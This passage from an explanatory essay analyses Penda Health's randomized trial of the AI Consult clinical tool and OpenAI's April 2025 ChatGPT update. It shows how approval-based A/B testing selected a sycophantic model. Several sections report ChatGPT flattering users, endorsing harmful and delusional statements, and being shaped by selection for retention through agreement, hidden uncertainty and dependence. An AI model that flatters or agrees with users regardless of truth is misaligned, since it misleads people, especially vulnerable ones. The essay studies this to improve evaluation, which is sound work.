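| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Went to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

In the raw figures, patients did very slightly worse with the tool. Their odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 1.08 times as high. But the main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the individual officer, favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

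The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups saw their patients in different places. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can change the sign of a result:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
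| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

Patients in each clinic do better with the tool, but the combined results make it look harmful because most of the patients who had it came to the clinic where treatment fails more often anyway. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure is the better guide to Penda's tool because it mostly compares patients within the same clinic. But it relies more on the statistical model than it would if the researchers had drawn lots clinic by clinic, as Penda had done a few months earlier.

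Neither figure shows that patients benefited. The adjusted analysis corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which required about 9,000 patients. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients, so a drop from 2% to 1.5% would have required roughly 36,000. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. A modest benefit would still matter, because Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, and five fewer failures per 1,000 would spare 2,000 patients.

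A halving was probably too much to hope for. Many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The two Penda studies give a rough idea of how much this matters. If the tool prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the first study suggests, and five treatment failures, it prevents about 14 errors for each failure it prevents.

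Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from the tool. In the earlier rollout, clinicians with AI Consult gradually triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt, which suggests they were learning better habits. Penda has only a little over 100 clinical officers, so many in the trial's control group had probably used the tool until the week before. If they kept those habits, the trial would underestimate the benefit.

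### Why the trial stopped at 9,691

Early in the trial, its sponsor, the health nonprofit PATH, asked two independent academics how many more patients the trial would need to find out whether the tool prevents deaths and other serious events. They said more than 100,000, which would have taken nearly two and a half years at the pace of the original trial. The researchers and their partners decided this was too much and finished the trial as planned. Bilal Mateen of PATH gives a figure of about 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

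This was a reasonable decision for Penda. Nearly all its clinical officers were already taking part, and the model would have been badly out of date by the end of a longer trial. The tool cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so Penda could sensibly keep it without proof that patients recover faster. Knowing whether they do matters more for everyone else, since Mateen hopes to bring the tool to health systems around the world. If those systems introduced it to their clinics in random order and recorded the same outcomes, together they could reach 100,000 patients without any one of them running a huge trial.

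Most of the favourable results for AI Consult concern surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the outcomes people care about because they are quicker or easier to observe. When the trial's expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. These results are strong, but good advice helps a patient only if it changes what the officer does and that change makes a difference to the patient. The panel judged 92% of a sample of red-alert advice to be safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 20% of those visits. The researchers also detected no improvement in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, though that comparison included few patients.

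The patient outcome could also miss important effects. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she says, she would have sent him home. His cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial would have counted his visit as a success.

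### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's problem was different, because the measure it used could improve while the product got worse. The company often updates the models behind ChatGPT without renaming them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that an update had to go through that spring:

1. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and other tasks.
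2. Experienced testers talked to it and judged how it felt to use. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests looked mainly for help that the model might give to malicious users. They also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
4. An A/B test gave the model to a small number of users. Staff looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and how much people used it.

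None of the checks measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of whether they are right. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that research part of its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy.

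For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that a version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and, according to three employees, set up an online channel to discuss its sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly wrong. On either account, the company gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' unease.

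OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes more worrying answers, in which it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April, three days after completing the release, it began restoring the previous version.

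According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company had expanded the update from a small test to all of them in about a day. Pausing the rollout at 5% of users would still have exposed up to 25 million people, but it would have spared the other 475 million, and users would still have complained publicly.

### Why approval could not reveal the harm

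A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so ratings are useful for finding wrong or unhelpful answers. Flattery is an exception because it works by pleasing people. The A/B test could measure only a total:

change in approval = change due to better answers + change due to flattery

The total can rise even when the answers get worse. A larger test would have measured the total more precisely but would not have separated its two parts. With 100 million users, OpenAI would only have been more certain that people liked the update. The ratings also weren't an independent check, because OpenAI had already used the same kind of rating to train the model.

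The public noticed within hours what the test had missed, perhaps partly because people could compare the replies they posted. A person who hears that their idea is brilliant has nothing to compare the praise with, but once thousands of people post the same praise for very different ideas, it is obviously meaningless. The people at most risk were also the least likely to complain, since someone whose delusion the chatbot confirms may be its most satisfied user.

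Patients can make the same mistake about doctors. In the first Penda study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues found this after the fact, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But they plausibly suggest that people who expect a medicine are content when they get one, whether or not they need it.

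Restoring the old version didn't solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. An A/B test compares two versions, so it can't reveal a fault that both share. Even a test that counted flattering answers would have shown only that the March version flattered people less than the April one. To find out whether either was acceptable, OpenAI needed a fixed standard, such as the share of bad plans that a model should criticise.

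### Selection for retention

If a company chooses updates by keeping whichever version brings the most people back, it also selects for whatever traits tend to come with retention. A chatbot can bring people back by being useful, but also by agreeing with them, ending every answer with another question, hiding its uncertainty or encouraging them to depend on it.

Small effects can accumulate. Suppose that for each update a company tests five candidates and launches the one with the highest return rate, which will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean of the five. If flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with the return rate, the winner will be more flattering than the average candidate by

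0.3 × 1.16 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

If each update starts from the last winner and the candidates keep varying as much as before, ten updates will raise flattery by about 3.5 standard deviations, even though nobody has measured flattery or wanted more of it.

The example assumes that nothing counteracts the effect. In practice, a company tests for accuracy and safety before the A/B test, and an A/B test that picks one of five candidates has far less influence on a model than its training does. The April update is imperfect evidence for the argument, because the training on ratings probably produced most of the flattery. The A/B test then picked the flattering version from the candidates and gave managers a reason to launch it.

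A company can't treat more use of its chatbot as a sign that its users are better off. OpenAI defends its interest in retention by saying that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, and often they do. But in late 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harms anyone, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

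### What OpenAI has changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and said it would give more weight to testers' judgement and users' long-term satisfaction.

PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. Sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6% in targeted tests. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. So OpenAI can now measure sycophancy in ordinary conversations, and could track it alongside approval in every A/B test.

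Anthropic also reports, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. An average across all subjects would hide these higher rates.

The pressure to please users hasn't gone away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Stanford researchers who tracked the known weaknesses of language models found that nearly half had disappeared but three had grown, including the tendency to agree with users, according to Губайловский's November 2026 report in Russian, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают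 ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

### Choosing what to measure

OpenAI ran a randomized comparison before launching a release that it had to withdraw within days. It would therefore have met a duty to test that required only such a comparison. The duty also has to cover which outcomes are measured. A deployer should write down how its system could please people or appear to perform well while making them worse off, and measure whether that happens.

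Return visits may be a misleading measure for the hospital group. If the assistant led doctors to prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics, patients might go home satisfied and not come back, so the return rate would fall. The group should therefore have independent doctors review a sample of prescriptions from both sets of clinics, without knowing which clinics had the assistant. Its decision rule should cover the case where return visits fall but bad prescriptions rise.

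The people running a trial should decide beforehand how much harm it needs to rule out. The researchers in Sweden's breast screening trial set such a limit for missed cancers, but the Penda researchers did not set one. If they had decided at the start to accept at most five extra treatment failures per 1,000 patients, their result would have met that limit, since its upper bound was one extra failure per 1,000. That would have been a useful finding about a cheap tool that improves notes.

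A deployer should let experts delay a launch but shouldn't accept their approval as proof of benefit. OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy even though the numbers looked good. At Penda, experts rated the notes highly, but the patients' results remained uncertain. Experts were also inconsistent in the first Penda study, where two doctors rating the same visit agreed about whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. The delay can be short if someone uses it to measure what worries the experts. In perhaps two days, OpenAI could have taken a few hundred conversations from its A/B test, mixed in some from the old version, and asked testers to count the answers that praised a bad idea.

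A badly chosen measure can be worse than having none, because managers can use it to overrule people who have noticed a problem. OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users. Without those signals, the testers' doubts would have been harder to dismiss. Penda could have made a similar mistake in April 2025 by switching AI Consult on for everyone. All the clinicians who answered its survey said the tool had improved their care, and Penda had found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. Half of its clinical officers still worked without the tool for another 12 weeks so that researchers could find out what happened to the patients.
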